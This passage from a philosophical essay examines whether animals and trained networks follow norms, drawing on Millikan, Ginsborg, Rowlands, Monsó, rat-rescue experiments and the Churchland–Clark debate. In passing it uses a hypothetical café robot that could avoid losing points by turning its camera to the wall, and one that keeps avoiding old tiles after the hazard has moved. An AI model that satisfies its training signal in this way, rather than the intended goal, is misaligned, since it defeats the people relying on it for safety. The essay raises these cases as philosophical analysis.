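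This also separates what the fly does from what it is supposed to do. Suppose every healthy male has a blind spot for images moving at those speeds. The males' dispositions then fit the quoverfly rule, but the blind spot never helped an ancestor to reproduce, so a male that stays put still fails to do what he is supposed to do. A gust of wind might also turn a male to the right angle, but he would then conform to the rule he is supposed to follow only by accident.

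The turn serves a further rule, which is that a male who sees a female should catch her. Males are much worse at following this one, since they often chase birds and midges. It would be more accurate to say that they dart after anything that takes up about half a degree of their field of view. But only catching females produced descendants, so that is the purpose of the chase, however often it fails.

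The argument assumes, as Millikan acknowledges, that some properties are natural and others artificial. It needs this assumption because the quoverfly rule contains a needless complication only if the hoverfly rule really is simpler, and not just simpler in our vocabulary. Kripke's sceptic could question the assumption, though ordinary scientific explanation seems to need it too.

### Training in place of natural selection

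Most of what people and dogs do is learned, so Millikan has to explain how an individual acquires purposes that its ancestors never had. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later avoid that taste, but not the nesting material it had been carrying. Selection evidently favoured a mechanism for following a general rule about tastes and illness. If a rat falls ill after eating soap, the rule gives it the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan treats a circus poodle on a bicycle in the same way. It makes the audience laugh by accident, but it balances on purpose, because it is using learning abilities that evolved because they helped its ancestors get food.

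The biological-function account does not cover neural networks as it stands, because a network did not inherit its learning mechanism from ancestors that survived by using it. One could say that the network gets its purposes from its engineers, as a thermostat does. But training resembles natural selection in that the weights have their present values partly because of how earlier changes affected the score. Some engineers even keep a population of networks, copy the best performers with small random changes and discard the rest.

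If such a history can count, Millikan's reasoning applies to the passing distances. The rule 20v explains why the network did well on its three examples, and the added term adds nothing to that explanation because it was zero each time. By that reasoning, a network that leaves 20 centimetres at 4 kilometres per hour has malfunctioned, even if its weights make it do so every time.

The result is less welcome for the café robot that loses points for stepping on dark tiles. In the fly's history, reproduction depended on catching a female, and the turn was only a means to that. The robot's training selected for a high score, and the scoring program registered tiles, not burns. So a robot that keeps avoiding the old tiles after the owner has moved the hatch is doing what its training selected it to do. Keeping people safe is only the engineers' purpose. It could become the robot's purpose too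 if the owner scrapped robots that scalded people and copied those that did not, because safety would then help to explain which robots were still around. A training history can supply a standard of correctness, though not necessarily the one the trainers intended.

### A norm for the fly or for the biologist

Even if Millikan has found the right rule, it may be a norm only for the people who study the fly. Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, defends her against the philosopher Martin Kusch, who objects that a literal norm needs an authority that introduces it and punishes deviation. Evolution has no such authority, so Kusch thinks talk of biological norms is only a metaphor. Pelland replies that Kusch has assumed what he needed to prove. If norms come from authorities, something must make the authority's own rulings correct, and appealing to a further authority would start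 a regress. Appealing to the community's agreement doesn't solve the problem either, because a sceptic can ask whether its members have been agreeing or only "quagreeing".

This is a good reply to the demand for an authority. Functions also seem not to depend on observers. Whether the turning mechanism survived because it brought males to females is a question of natural history, and the answer would be the same if nobody had ever studied hoverflies. But a male that misses every female is like Sellars's silent clock in that he is defective and nothing in him need register the defect. In a later passage that Pelland quotes, Millikan describes biological norms as non-evaluative measures from which something can depart, as a person's height can depart from the average. Function can therefore explain why a creature tracks a norm without showing that the creature treats anything as wrong.

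Pelland tries to close this gap with expectations. Infants and animals look longer at apparently impossible events, and Pelland suggests that they have the same feeling of "fit" or "ought" as an adult who hears someone say that 57 + 68 makes 5. But "supposed to" has two meanings. A ball is supposed to stop when it hits a wall, in the sense that we predict it will. If it seems to pass through, we stare, but we don't think the ball has made a mistake, whereas the person who says 5 has made one. Longer looking shows that a prediction has failed, and an infant could make predictions without having any idea of a mistake.

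Pelland also traces addition back to inborn systems for handling quantities. One of these, the approximate number system, estimates how many things are present, less precisely as the number grows. It could help rule out 5 as the sum of 68 and 57. But it would hardly distinguish 125 from 126, so it might not rule out a rival to addition that was off by one for large numbers. People must build something on these systems to get exact addition, and Pelland grants that researchers have not settled how they do it.

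### Taking a response to fit

Ginsborg rejects Kripke's early assumption that the woman can be confident she should say 125 only if she already knows what she meant by "plus". Ginsborg argues that 125 is the appropriate thing for the woman to say given the sums she has already done, whatever she meant by "plus". Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, which is, very roughly, normativity that does not depend on conforming to a rule the agent has already recognised.

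She asks us to imagine a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people, as children learn to count by ones. The child reaches 40 and says 42, and an adult asks whether she should have said 43. The child cannot say what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38, and she may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" But the suggestion surprises her, and she insists that 42 comes next. In an example that involves less speech, a child has laid out wooden rods of two, four, six and eight units and is sure that the ten-unit rod goes next, without having grasped that each rod is two units longer than the last.

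Ginsborg compares such children with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. The training explains why the parrot says "green" and not the German "grün". But if everything in its training was green, opaque and inedible, the training does not explain why the parrot goes on to say "green" when it sees a green apple. Explaining that requires the parrot's inborn tendency to generalise in one way and not another. Children have such tendencies too, and a network's design and training method play a similar role. According to Ginsborg, the child differs because she takes her response to be appropriate, whereas the parrot responds "blindly". Ginsborg assumes this about the parrot without arguing for it, and she does not claim that no animal could have a sense of fit.

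She uses this notion to answer Kripke. On her view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums and, in giving each one, to take it as appropriate to one's earlier answers. If the woman forgets to carry and says 115, her answer is a mistake because it is not what she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

Another child might feel just as strongly that 43 follows 40. Ginsborg answers that our intuition in favour of 42 does not lose its authority because someone could have a different one. This is plausible for children learning to count among people who share the intuition, but harder to apply to other species. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we cannot, so a bee might group flowers in a way that looks arbitrary to us, and we could not rely on our intuition to judge whether the bee had gone on as it should.

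### Fit and confidence

Ginsborg concedes that she cannot definitively rule out the possibility that the child's apparent sense of fit is only a complex of feelings, such as confidence or the expectation of praise. She prefers her own reading mainly because it offers a promising solution to Kripke's puzzle. She also argues that sorting green things would not help a child acquire the concept green unless the child came to see them as belonging together. Neither reason gives an experimenter much to look for. On her account, the child's natural way of generalising, rather than the sense of fit, explains why the child says 42, so a creature without any sense of fit could produce the same sequence.

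A sense of fit is different from confidence. A thief can be confident that a lock will open without thinking that he ought to open it. Many image-recognition networks give each label a number that engineers treat as a degree of confidence. A high number for "green" indicates that the label probably meets the standard the network was trained on, but the network need not have any attitude toward that standard.

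An experimenter could try to separate a sense of fit from habit by training an animal to sort coloured blocks and then rewarding every placement, right or wrong. While the animal is away, someone puts a red block among the green ones. If the animal moves it back for no extra reward, that is better evidence of a sense of fit than quick and steady sorting. Habit might still explain the behaviour, since a misplaced block could trigger the trained movement. The case for a sense of fit would be stronger if the animal ignored the same mixture of blocks in a heap that was never part of the task.

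Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, distinguishes two readings of Ginsborg that differ on how much the child must understand. On the first, the child has no conception of what she is doing, and 42 is simply appropriate. Thornton objects that it is hard to see how she differs from the parrot unless she is trying to do something at which she could fail. On the second, she has a local conception, perhaps only for numbers below 100 or for the bright greens of toys, which she can express by showing what goes with what. This distinguishes her from the parrot, but Kripke's sceptic can then ask which local rule her demonstrations express. Thornton favours the local conception and concludes that Kripke's challenge needs a different answer.

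The local conception is more useful for learners without language, because demonstrating requires no words. An ape that repeatedly put a misplaced tool back could show that it had some grasp of where the tool belonged. But its sense of fit would then be less primitive than Ginsborg wanted.

Miller objects that the history a response is supposed to fit can include slips, as real children's histories do. Suppose a child has counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. If 42 is still what fits, we seem to be ignoring the 15 as a mistake, but we can call it a mistake only if we already know which rule she was following. Miller adds that speakers remember few of their past uses of a word and that no two speakers have the same history. The point about memory seems less serious, because a history can shape someone's sense of fit after she has forgotten it. The point about slips applies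 to almost any trained animal, since trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing. A dog may well learn the main pattern despite a few badly timed treats, but this shows only which pattern it picked up.

*Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'* (Haddock, 2011) critically examines Ginsborg's claim to have avoided the sceptical regress, and *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge* concludes that primitive normativity is not a viable way out of Kripke's dilemma. One worry is that a child who takes 42 to be appropriate must already have some concept of appropriateness, and a sceptic could ask what fixes the content of that concept. Ginsborg replies that this concept is a special case, because having it does not seem to depend on continuing a series of earlier uses. She accepts that her theory takes for granted this one attitude, of taking something to be appropriate. The theory therefore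 cannot explain what a parrot would need to gain to have the attitude, which is what we would most like to know about animals and machines.

### From a sense of fit to thoughts about what should be

Danón (2019), in a paper also titled *Animal Normativity*, considers how Ginsborg's idea might apply to animals. Adult chimpanzees usually tolerate infants jumping on them and stealing their food. When an adult attacks an infant, females often protest loudly, including some with no stake in the conflict. Danón suggests that the females need not have a general thought such as "one must not hurt infants". They may just sense that this act, here and now, is inappropriate. In *Naïve normativity*, Kristin Andrews also builds on Ginsborg to describe how social animals might reason about what others should do.

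This requires more of primitive normativity than Ginsborg does. On her account, a child counting by twos who takes 42 to be appropriate thinks that another child's 43 is not, but she need not think that he has made a mistake, since for all she knows he is saying numbers at random. To see him as mistaken, she must also suppose, for example, that he is counting by twos too. The chimpanzees have more than a sense of what fits if they regard the attacker as having done wrong, but they may have less if they are only alarmed by the attack.

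Danón also describes a richer capacity for what she calls robust ought-thoughts, which represent how things should be, as distinct from how they are. She draws on the psychologist Josef Perner, who argued that children begin at about two to keep several models of a situation in mind without confusing them with reality, as they do in pretend play. In his view, they do not understand that these models are representations until three or four. An ought-thought would be another such model, used as a standard. It would have to apply to others as well as to the animal itself, motivate action and sometimes override what the animal wants. But the animal would not need to think about its own motives, which Korsgaard does require.

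The difference should show when the act is not in front of the animal. Danón repeats an anecdote from the primatologist Frans de Waal about Arnhem Zoo, where no chimpanzee got its evening meal until all of them had come indoors. One night two adolescent females refused to come in. The keepers gave them a separate room to protect them, but the next morning the whole colony chased and bit them. The others may have compared what the two had done with what everyone ought to do at night. Or they may have marked the two as targets while they waited for their food, or stayed angry about the delay. It is impossible to tell from a single episode which explanation is right, and Danón offers a version of the second.

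Danón finds planning, inventing rules, and using pictures or models as instructions more promising. Planning seems the weakest of these, because an animal can represent a result it wants and work towards it without thinking that the result ought to come about. A robot that compares its camera image with a picture of its goal can also work towards a result without thinking this.

Models are more promising. Chimpanzees can use a scale model of a room to find food or objects hidden in the real one, but this shows only that they can treat a model as a guide to how things are. Danón would like to see a chimpanzee use a map to decide where things should go. Suppose a chimpanzee sees a model with a cup on a shelf, and then puts the real cup on the real shelf without any reward. It might be using the model as a standard, or it might only be copying. If it also objected when another chimpanzee took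 the cup down, and left the cup there even when it wanted to drink, its behaviour would be much harder to explain without a thought about where the cup ought to be.

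## The view that feelings can track moral considerations

Another's suffering can upset a creature that has no thoughts about how things ought to be. When a dog whines and pushes its nose under the arm of a crying child, the child's distress seems to move the dog directly. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that an impulse like this can give an animal a moral reason for what it does, although the animal cannot reflect on the reason or state it.

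### Acting for a moral reason without answering for it

Philosophers usually distinguish moral patients, whose interests others ought to take into account, from moral agents, who can also be held responsible for what they do. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, adds the moral subject, which is any creature that is at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations. A moral subject can act from good or bad motives without deserving praise or blame.

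The argument relies on the fact that emotions can be misguided. A man's anger at a colleague for taking his umbrella is misguided if she took her own. If the anger is not misguided, she did something wrong, and in Rowlands's terms the anger tracks the proposition that she did something wrong. A creature can have such an emotion without being able to think the proposition it tracks.

Suppose a rat becomes distressed when a companion struggles in water. The companion's distress is a bad-making feature, meaning it makes the situation bad. If a mechanism in the rat reliably makes it distressed when others are, and this distress moves it to help, then its emotion tracks the proposition that the companion's distress is bad. On Rowlands's view, the rat acts for a moral reason, even though it has not judged anything to be bad.

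Korsgaard would object that the rat cannot step back from its motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals, Rowlands finds similar reasoning in Kantian and Aristotelian writers. They hold that a creature has no control over its motives if it cannot scrutinise them. They also argue that if it can neither embrace nor resist a motive, it makes no sense to say that it should do either, so the motive cannot supply a moral reason.

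Rowlands replies that scrutiny does not explain control. Suppose a woman feels an urge to shout at a waiter, notices the urge and judges that she ought not to act on it. Her judgment also occurs in her mind, and we can ask what gives her control over it. If nothing does, she has no more control over her judgment than the dog has over its urge. If a further judgment does, the same question arises about that one.

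This shows at most that scrutiny is not enough for control, and it could still be necessary. But Rowlands may not need to deny that. If scrutiny never supplies the control that his opponents want, and people still act for moral reasons, then acting for moral reasons doesn't require that control. A Kantian could answer that the woman who weighs her urge is already exercising control and needs nothing further to have it. The two sides would then disagree about what control is, and the regress would not settle that disagreement.

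Rowlands also appeals to the case of two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in Merseyside in 1993. He argues that their motives were evil even if they were too young to be full moral agents. The case is a good reason to separate the quality of a motive from the responsibility of whoever has it, but it is weaker evidence about rats, since ten-year-olds can talk and reflect a good deal.

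### Empathy without mindreading

Helping someone because she is suffering seems to require knowing that she is suffering. Many researchers doubt that most animals can mindread, that is, attribute mental states to others. Monsó, in *Morality without mindreading*, argues that they don't need to. She describes a hypothetical emotion called minimal moral empathy, which a creature has if:

1. it can detect distress behaviour in others;
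2. a reliable mechanism turns this detection into emotional contagion, so that the creature catches the feeling;
3. the resulting emotion has the other's distress behaviour as its object;
4. the emotion includes an urge to do something friendly towards the other.

Her example is Higgins, whom she eventually asks us to imagine as a dog. Higgins is sad that Jane is crying and wants to comfort her. He responds to her tears and sobs, and need not know what lies behind them. If Jane is crying over a sad film, his sadness is misguided, but it still tracks the proposition that her distress is bad. The noise of a vacuum cleaner may also distress him, but that sensitivity is not moral because the noise has no moral importance.

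The philosopher Shaun Nichols had argued that an animal without mindreading would experience another's distress like bad music, which it could stop equally well by leaving the room. Someone who represents the other's suffering still represents it after leaving, and so still has a motive to help. Monsó answers that Higgins's distress is about Jane's behaviour and can also persist after he has gone. She adds that mindreaders also escape distress, as when people change channels during dinner to avoid a tragic news story. This shows that an animal without mindreading could have an other-directed motive. Monsó takes no position on whether any animal does, which is an empirical question.

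### Hungry monkeys and shocked neighbours

In "'Altruistic' Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys" (1964), Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris trained monkeys to pull two chains for food. They then rewired the chain that gave more food so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in view. About two thirds of the fifteen monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it gave half as much food. One of the others stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another stopped for twelve. IAI's *Can animals be moral?* describes the monkey that stopped for twelve days as nearly starving itself.

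Giving up food for that long shows that the monkeys had a strong motive, but not what the motive was about. They may have found the other monkey's reaction to the shock more unpleasant than hunger.

An earlier experiment on rats provides weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* reports that a rat gave up its food because pressing the lever shocked a neighbour. The abstract of Church's (1959) *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* does not mention that the lever caused the shock. Rats pressing a bar slowed down when a neighbour showed pain, but they soon got used to it. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after another rat had received 30 seconds of shock. These rats slowed dramatically when they next witnessed another's pain, and the effect was still detectable after ten days. Rats that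 received shocks unconnected with another's pain slowed less, and rats that received none did not slow. The most natural explanation is that the first group had learned to treat a neighbour's pain as a warning of pain to themselves.

In a more recent experiment, pressing the lever did cause the shock. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let 24 rats choose between two levers that each gave one sugar pellet, and then made each rat's preferred lever shock a neighbour. Nine rats switched significantly to the other lever. In a control group of eight, the neighbours received similar shocks whichever lever the rats pressed, and none switched. In further tests, rats chose one pellet over two to spare the neighbour, but not one over three.

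The control group shows that the rats responded to what their own lever did, so general upset does not explain the switching. But a rat that only hated the squealing would also abandon a lever that caused it, and would have no reason to abandon one that didn't affect it.

### The soaked rat

In a rescue experiment, the helper has to do something new rather than stop doing something harmful. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, put one rat in 45 millimetres of water and its cagemate, the helper, on dry ground behind a door that only the helper could open. Nine of ten helpers learned to open it over twelve daily sessions of up to five minutes. They opened it more slowly when the pool held water but no rat, when it held neither, and when a toy rat replaced the soaked one. When the other compartment was dry, only one of eight helpers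 ever let its cagemate through.

The experimenters also swapped the roles, and the previously soaked rats learned to open the door faster than the first helpers had. We would expect this if a rat that knows what soaking is like feels more for its companion. But, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, these rats had also watched the door open from the other side.

In a final test, rats could open one door to a soaked companion or another to chocolate cereal. Rats that had learned to open doors by freeing a companion went to the companion first in 78% of trials, compared with 48% for those that had learned by getting cereal. Sato and colleagues infer that both groups valued helping more than food. That seems too strong, because 48% is about what chance would produce and none of the rats was short of food.

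Other researchers think the rats wanted company. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2017) found that rats preferred releasing a wet rat to releasing a dry one, but traced this preference to social contact and an attraction to being near the pool. Bernal-Gamboa, Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *Helping Behavior in Rats May Be Facilitated by Social Learning*, ran a partial replication with eight pairs, and the helpers did not learn to open the door. In a second experiment, they first let some rats get used to the box and watch a researcher open the door. Those rats eventually opened it an average of 8.5 times a session, compared with 1.1 for rats without this preparation. The helpers in the first experiment may therefore have failed because they feared the strange box, rather than because they were indifferent, but we still don't know why the prepared rats opened the door.

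The desire for company does not fully explain why rats free one another. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, reports that rats freed a soaked rat even when the door released it into a separate chamber where they could not meet it. It also describes rats that had freed trapped cagemates and then kept opening the traps just as often when the traps were empty. A rescue may therefore begin as a response to distress and continue as a habit.

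The explanation that the helper only ends its own discomfort is harder to rule out, because in most of these experiments relieving the other rat is also the easiest way to stop the squealing. The cereal compartment was part of the same box, so going there was hardly an escape. A better test would add a second door, leading to a comfortable chamber where the helper could not see or hear the other rat. If helpers regularly freed their companion before using that door, or came back to do so, Nichols's comparison with bad music would seem much less apt.

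Discomfort does not by itself make a motive selfish. A person who can't bear to see a child hurt is uncomfortable, but she wouldn't be satisfied by going where she can't see the child. Her motive is unselfish if only the child's relief would satisfy her. On present evidence, we don't know whether rats have motives like this.

### Is tracking too cheap?

If reliably responding to something that makes a situation bad, and relieving it, were enough for having a moral reason, a thermostat wired to a distress alarm would have one. It would turn on the heating whenever someone in a cold flat pressed a button, in new cases as well as old ones.

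The philosopher Tom Sorell raises a related worry in IAI's *Sorell vs Rowlands*. He points out that a five-year-old's scribbles might happen to look like a proof in formal logic without the child proving anything. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Rowlands requires a reliable connection rather than a single resemblance. But reliability would not fully answer Sorell, since a printer can reliably produce proofs without proving anything.

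Rowlands's definition of tracking does not exclude the thermostat either. Higgins's sadness is misguided when the distress he responds to is not really bad, so it follows trivially that the distress is bad when his sadness is not misguided. We could say the same of the thermostat by calling its response misguided whenever the distress is not bad. The definition is informative only if the creature's state already presents the distress as bad, and Rowlands and Monsó rely on the emotion to present it that way.

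Monsó also uses the emotion to distinguish Higgins from ants, which reliably free nestmates caught in a snare. She suggests that a chemical signal merely causes the ants to act, probably without feeling, whereas Higgins acts from an emotion about Jane. This answers the thermostat objection, but it means that we cannot tell whether a rescuer is a moral subject by watching the rescue; we need evidence about what produces the behaviour.

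There is some such evidence for rats. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given an anxiety-reducing drug failed to free a trapped cagemate but still opened the same kind of container for chocolate. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found that switching off the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in emotional contagion, stopped rats from avoiding the harmful lever without making them less flexible in general. So some emotional process helps to produce the rats' behaviour, which we can't say of the thermostat's.

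An impulse can be well aimed and still be misguided in a particular case. Higgins's impulse is well aimed even when Jane is only watching a film, because it responds to signs that usually go with distress. By contrast, a dog that runs to a crying child because crying children drop biscuits may comfort her, but only by luck. We could test whether the dog is after biscuits by removing them, much as Sato and colleagues removed the water.

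How well Higgins's emotion is aimed at suffering depends on what he does when the signs of suffering are misleading. If someone plays a recording of sobs and Higgins keeps trying to comfort the loudspeaker after sniffing it all over, he is responding to sobs rather than distress, like the café robot that avoids dark tiles after the danger has moved. A person might also rush in at first, but would normally stop on discovering the loudspeaker. Monsó allows an animal to respond to surface signs because they usually indicate suffering. This makes the emotion reliable enough in ordinary surroundings, but limits how far it can guide the animal in unusual ones.

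### Sympathy for the wrong individual

Sympathy can also respond reliably to distress while favoring some individuals over others. Rats free familiar partners in preference to strangers, according to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, although Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found that rats avoided harming strangers as much as they avoided harming cagemates. If two rats are in the water and a third always frees the one it knows, the third rat's emotion responds to real distress but gives the stranger's distress too little weight.

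Rowlands's account can accommodate this, because a moral reason need not be the best reason. A father who saves his own child before others acts from concern for the child, whatever we think he owed the other children. Fairness is harder to accommodate. Suppose one dog has taken another's food and whimpers when the owner takes it back. Higgins comforts the thief, but his sympathy doesn't depend on whether the thief had a claim to the food. The philosopher Beth Dixon therefore holds that moral compassion includes a judgment about whether its target deserves kindness.

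The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues more broadly that empathy can bias moral judgment and that morality does not require it. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) replies that moral competence involves more than judgment. This seems right, and it helps Rowlands, who was explaining motivation. But it also limits his conclusion, because sympathy can make an animal sensitive to one moral consideration without enabling it to weigh that consideration against others, let alone to do so impartially.

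An animal whose feelings track moral considerations does not necessarily follow a norm. The soaked rat's companion may track a norm of helping those in distress, but to follow it, the companion would also have to treat failing to help as unfitting, in itself or in other rats. Monsó says that Higgins should feel sad, but this standard is available to us as observers, and Higgins need not have any sense of falling short of it.

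### Whether the emotion has to be felt

Feeling is essential to Monsó's account because the proposition that Jane's distress is bad is implicit in how Higgins's emotion feels to him, and this replaces the judgment he cannot make. The drug and brain experiments do not establish that rats feel anything, since a process could function as an emotion does without any experience. But rats have nervous systems much like ours, which gives us some reason to think they have feelings.

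We have no comparable reason in the case of a café robot that loses points whenever its camera shows someone crying and learns to fetch a member of staff. On Monsó's account, the robot is not a moral subject unless it has feelings, however reliably it helps.

Someone could keep Rowlands's emphasis on reliable response but drop the requirement of feeling. The robot would then need an internal state that does what the emotion does in Higgins. The state would have to be about the person in distress, count against leaving things as they are, compete with the robot's other goals and persist when the person is out of view. A robot could meet these conditions, unlike a thermostat. But the difference would be one of complexity, and it is not clear why greater complexity should turn a mere cause into a moral reason if nothing matters to the robot.

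Nichols's objection would also apply more directly to the robot than to the rat. The robot loses points only when its camera shows someone crying, so it could avoid losing points just as well by turning the camera to the wall.

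## The view that a trained network can hold moral knowledge without rules

Paul Churchland bases his account of moral knowledge on skill rather than feeling. He holds that a person knows right from wrong much as she knows faces. Experience has trained her brain to recognise kinds of situation and respond to them, and a rule such as "do not steal" is only a thin summary of what she can do. A creature could have this skill without having the rule, and in principle a machine could too.

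Churchland (2015) gives several reasons in *Rules* for doubting that moral behaviour depends on rules. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions cannot state a rule, yet their young have to learn which behaviour their elders will punish. An adult chimpanzee may scold a juvenile for snatching food from an infant, and return it to the infant. Churchland also recalls an aunt who could not produce or understand language after a stroke, but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Skilled basketball players cannot put into words most of what they know, and a novice who memorised 10,000 rules could not find the right one in time to make a pass.

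Churchland's aunt had talked for decades before her stroke, so her case suggests that moral skill can outlast language, but not that it can develop without it. The point about speed is a good objection to the idea that people look up rules one at a time, though a rule once learned in words might have become a fast habit. Churchland also assumes a good deal about lions when he describes their sharing a kill as an example of distributive justice.

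### Sorting by likeness

Churchland uses a small model that recognises emotions in faces to explain how a network could have such a skill. The model's 4,096 input units register the brightness of points in a picture. Each connects to all 80 units of a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The middle layer feeds five output units that stand for emotions such as happiness and fear.

At any moment, the activity of the middle layer consists of 80 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in an 80-dimensional space called the activation space. Before training, the points for happy and sad faces are scattered at random. Afterwards, the points for happy faces lie close together and some way from those for sad faces. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, or typical case, and the network in effect sorts a new face by the prototype it most resembles. Churchland thinks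 brains sort conduct in the same way, with clusters for lying, cheating, stealing and so on, and similar vices near one another.

Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), supports the comparison by citing Boswell, a patient with brain damage from an infection. When Boswell looked at pictures of violent scenes, he missed the hostility in people's faces and made up innocent explanations of what was happening. He still noticed hostility in voices. Being able to talk about the scenes evidently did not compensate for what he could no longer see in them. This suggests that some moral judgements depend on trained perception, although Boswell may have lost only the ability to read faces, not a specifically moral ability.

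### Four cases and a boundary

Suppose a network has only two middle units, so we can draw its activation space on paper. After the network is trained on four cases, one unit responds to how much an owner loses when somebody takes a thing, and the other to how willing the owner is, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Situation | Loss | Willingness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a biscuit that a friend holds out | 1 | 9 | acceptable |
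| Borrowing a pencil from someone who often lends it | 3 | 7 | acceptable |
| Taking a banana from a classmate's bag | 7 | 3 | wrong |
| Taking lunch money from a coat | 9 | 1 | wrong |

The average of the acceptable cases is (2, 8), and the average of the wrong ones is (8, 2). If the network sorts by the nearer average, the boundary is the line on which loss equals willingness. Now a child takes a crayon from the desk of an absent classmate, at (4, 3). We can compare the squared distances to the two prototypes:

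to "acceptable": (4 − 2)² + (3 − 8)² = 29

to "wrong": (4 − 8)² + (3 − 2)² = 17

The crayon is closer to the wrong cases, so the network classifies taking the crayon as wrong, although nobody gave it a rule about crayons. Real networks have far more dimensions and usually more complicated boundaries. Their engineers do not choose what the middle units respond to and often have no word for it.

In Churchland's own example, a schoolgirl sees Johnny take a banana from the bag next to Michael and at once sees a theft. But perhaps Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny that morning. In our two dimensions, Johnny taking back his own banana could occupy the same point as Johnny stealing Michael's, since Michael loses as much and is just as unwilling, so no boundary could separate the two. The network would need a further dimension for ownership and some way of retaining what happened earlier.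 Churchland therefore gives an important role to recurrent networks, in which activity loops back so that the response to one event can depend on those before it. Whether a network can track the norm against stealing depends on whether its training has produced the dimensions needed to distinguish stealing from other kinds of taking.

Churchland also points out that children who grow up among bad examples may learn very well and still acquire twisted prototypes. Good learning therefore does not guarantee that a learner has picked up the norms of the wider society.

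On this account, people who disagree morally often place the same case near different prototypes. Churchland's example is abortion, where one side likens the early foetus to a clutch of cells and the other to a defenceless person. He thinks quoting rules rarely settles such disputes. Each side tries instead to point out features that will make the other see the case differently.

### What moral talk adds

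People usually draw attention to such features by talking about them, and the philosopher Andy Clark thinks Churchland gives this talk too little credit. In his reply in Campbell and Hunter's collection *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (2000), Clark accepts that brains sort cases by prototype but objects to treating moral maxims as a pale reflection of that ability. He compares maxims to a plough, which lets a farmer work ground she could not work without it and so is not a poor copy of her skill with her hands.

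Clark's main example of what language makes possible is solving problems together. Suppose the dark tiles in the café block the only route without steps, so customers in wheelchairs cannot reach the garden. The staff know how they move around the kitchen, and the customers know how much trouble the detour causes them, but neither group can pass its activation patterns to the other. They have to summarize their needs, make proposals and raise objections until they find an arrangement everyone can accept. Clark thinks much of moral thought consists of this sort of negotiation.

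He also argues that labels help people learn. Once a poker player has learned to call both 9, 10, jack, queen, king and 10, jack, queen, king, ace a straight, she can see at a glance what the two hands share. Words such as "promise" and "duty" may similarly help a learner notice patterns in conduct that she would otherwise miss. Clark cites chimpanzees that solved harder matching problems after training with plastic tokens. Like Bermúdez, he also thinks that putting a thought into words keeps it stable while someone examines it.

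Negotiation does seem to need language or something very close to it. The argument about labels is weaker than it was in 2000. Clark relied on work with Chris Thornton suggesting that learning methods with no prior knowledge of a subject tend to find only its more superficial regularities. But networks with many layers now form intermediate categories of their own. DeepMind trained the chess program AlphaZero entirely on games against itself, and researchers later found that they could read human chess concepts from activity inside its network, including king safety, for which nobody had given it a label. However, AlphaZero played millions of games, each with a clear result, and children get far fewer lessons in keeping promises. Labels may still greatly reduce the amount of experience a learner needs.

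Churchland concedes a great deal to Clark in his reply, reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work*. He compares moral talk to doing long sums on paper, which is easier than keeping everything in our heads. Laws and public debate let a society accumulate wisdom over many lifetimes, discuss how to apply it and penalise violations consistently. He even thinks that most moral progress has taken place in institutions, and that the average modern North American has a character little better than that of someone in the ancient Levant.

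Churchland denies that language created moral reasoning. A rule against cruelty is useless to someone who cannot recognise cruelty, and a trained network does the recognising. Other social mammals share food, defend and deceive one another, and sometimes drive a member out, all without stated rules. Churchland thinks that people mostly manage without them too, and turn to rules when something has gone wrong.

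Clark replies in the same Campbell and Hunter volume that getting along skilfully with others is not enough for morality. He thinks moral thought involves giving reasons, questioning one's own desires and looking for solutions that respect several points of view, and that talk is part of what makes such thought moral. He compares this to arithmetic, where many animals can estimate quantities but, in his view, only creatures with numerals do mathematics. He admits that his examples are not moral ones and give his thesis only weak support. He also suspects that the disagreement depends on which parts of moral practice we consider central, and so is not really empirical.

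Much of the dispute seems to be about the word "moral". Clark's requirements are close to what it takes to accept a norm, and Churchland does not claim that wolves defend or revise norms in debate. So a network could track a norm, as Churchland's account implies, but be unable to accept one, as Clark's implies.

Clark has found a weakness in the idea that moral knowledge is knowing how to navigate the social world. A good con artist does this very well, and his victims may like him until he disappears. Churchland could answer that such skills damage the society on which the con artist depends. But then the standard for moral knowledge is how well the society does, and Churchland would have to explain how training makes an individual brain sensitive to that.

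### Flexible control

The philosopher Matteo Colombo agrees with Clark that humans are unusual but argues, against Clark, that moral cognition probably did not need language to emerge. The difference he emphasises is what the philosopher John Haugeland called norm-hungriness, a need or desire to create and keep a multitude of norms. Many of these norms are biologically arbitrary, like a rule about which hand should hold the fork. Colombo suggests that other animals cannot be motivated to behave in biologically arbitrary ways. An animal that helps another to its own disadvantage is not a counterexample, because helping affects the biological fitness of both.

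Colombo attributes norm-hungriness to what he calls florid control, roughly an exceptionally flexible ability to regulate one's own behaviour. It allows even a goal with no biological benefit to override an ordinary impulse. For example, a hungry guest who waits for her host to start eating restrains herself to follow a custom, and she may do so without inner speech.

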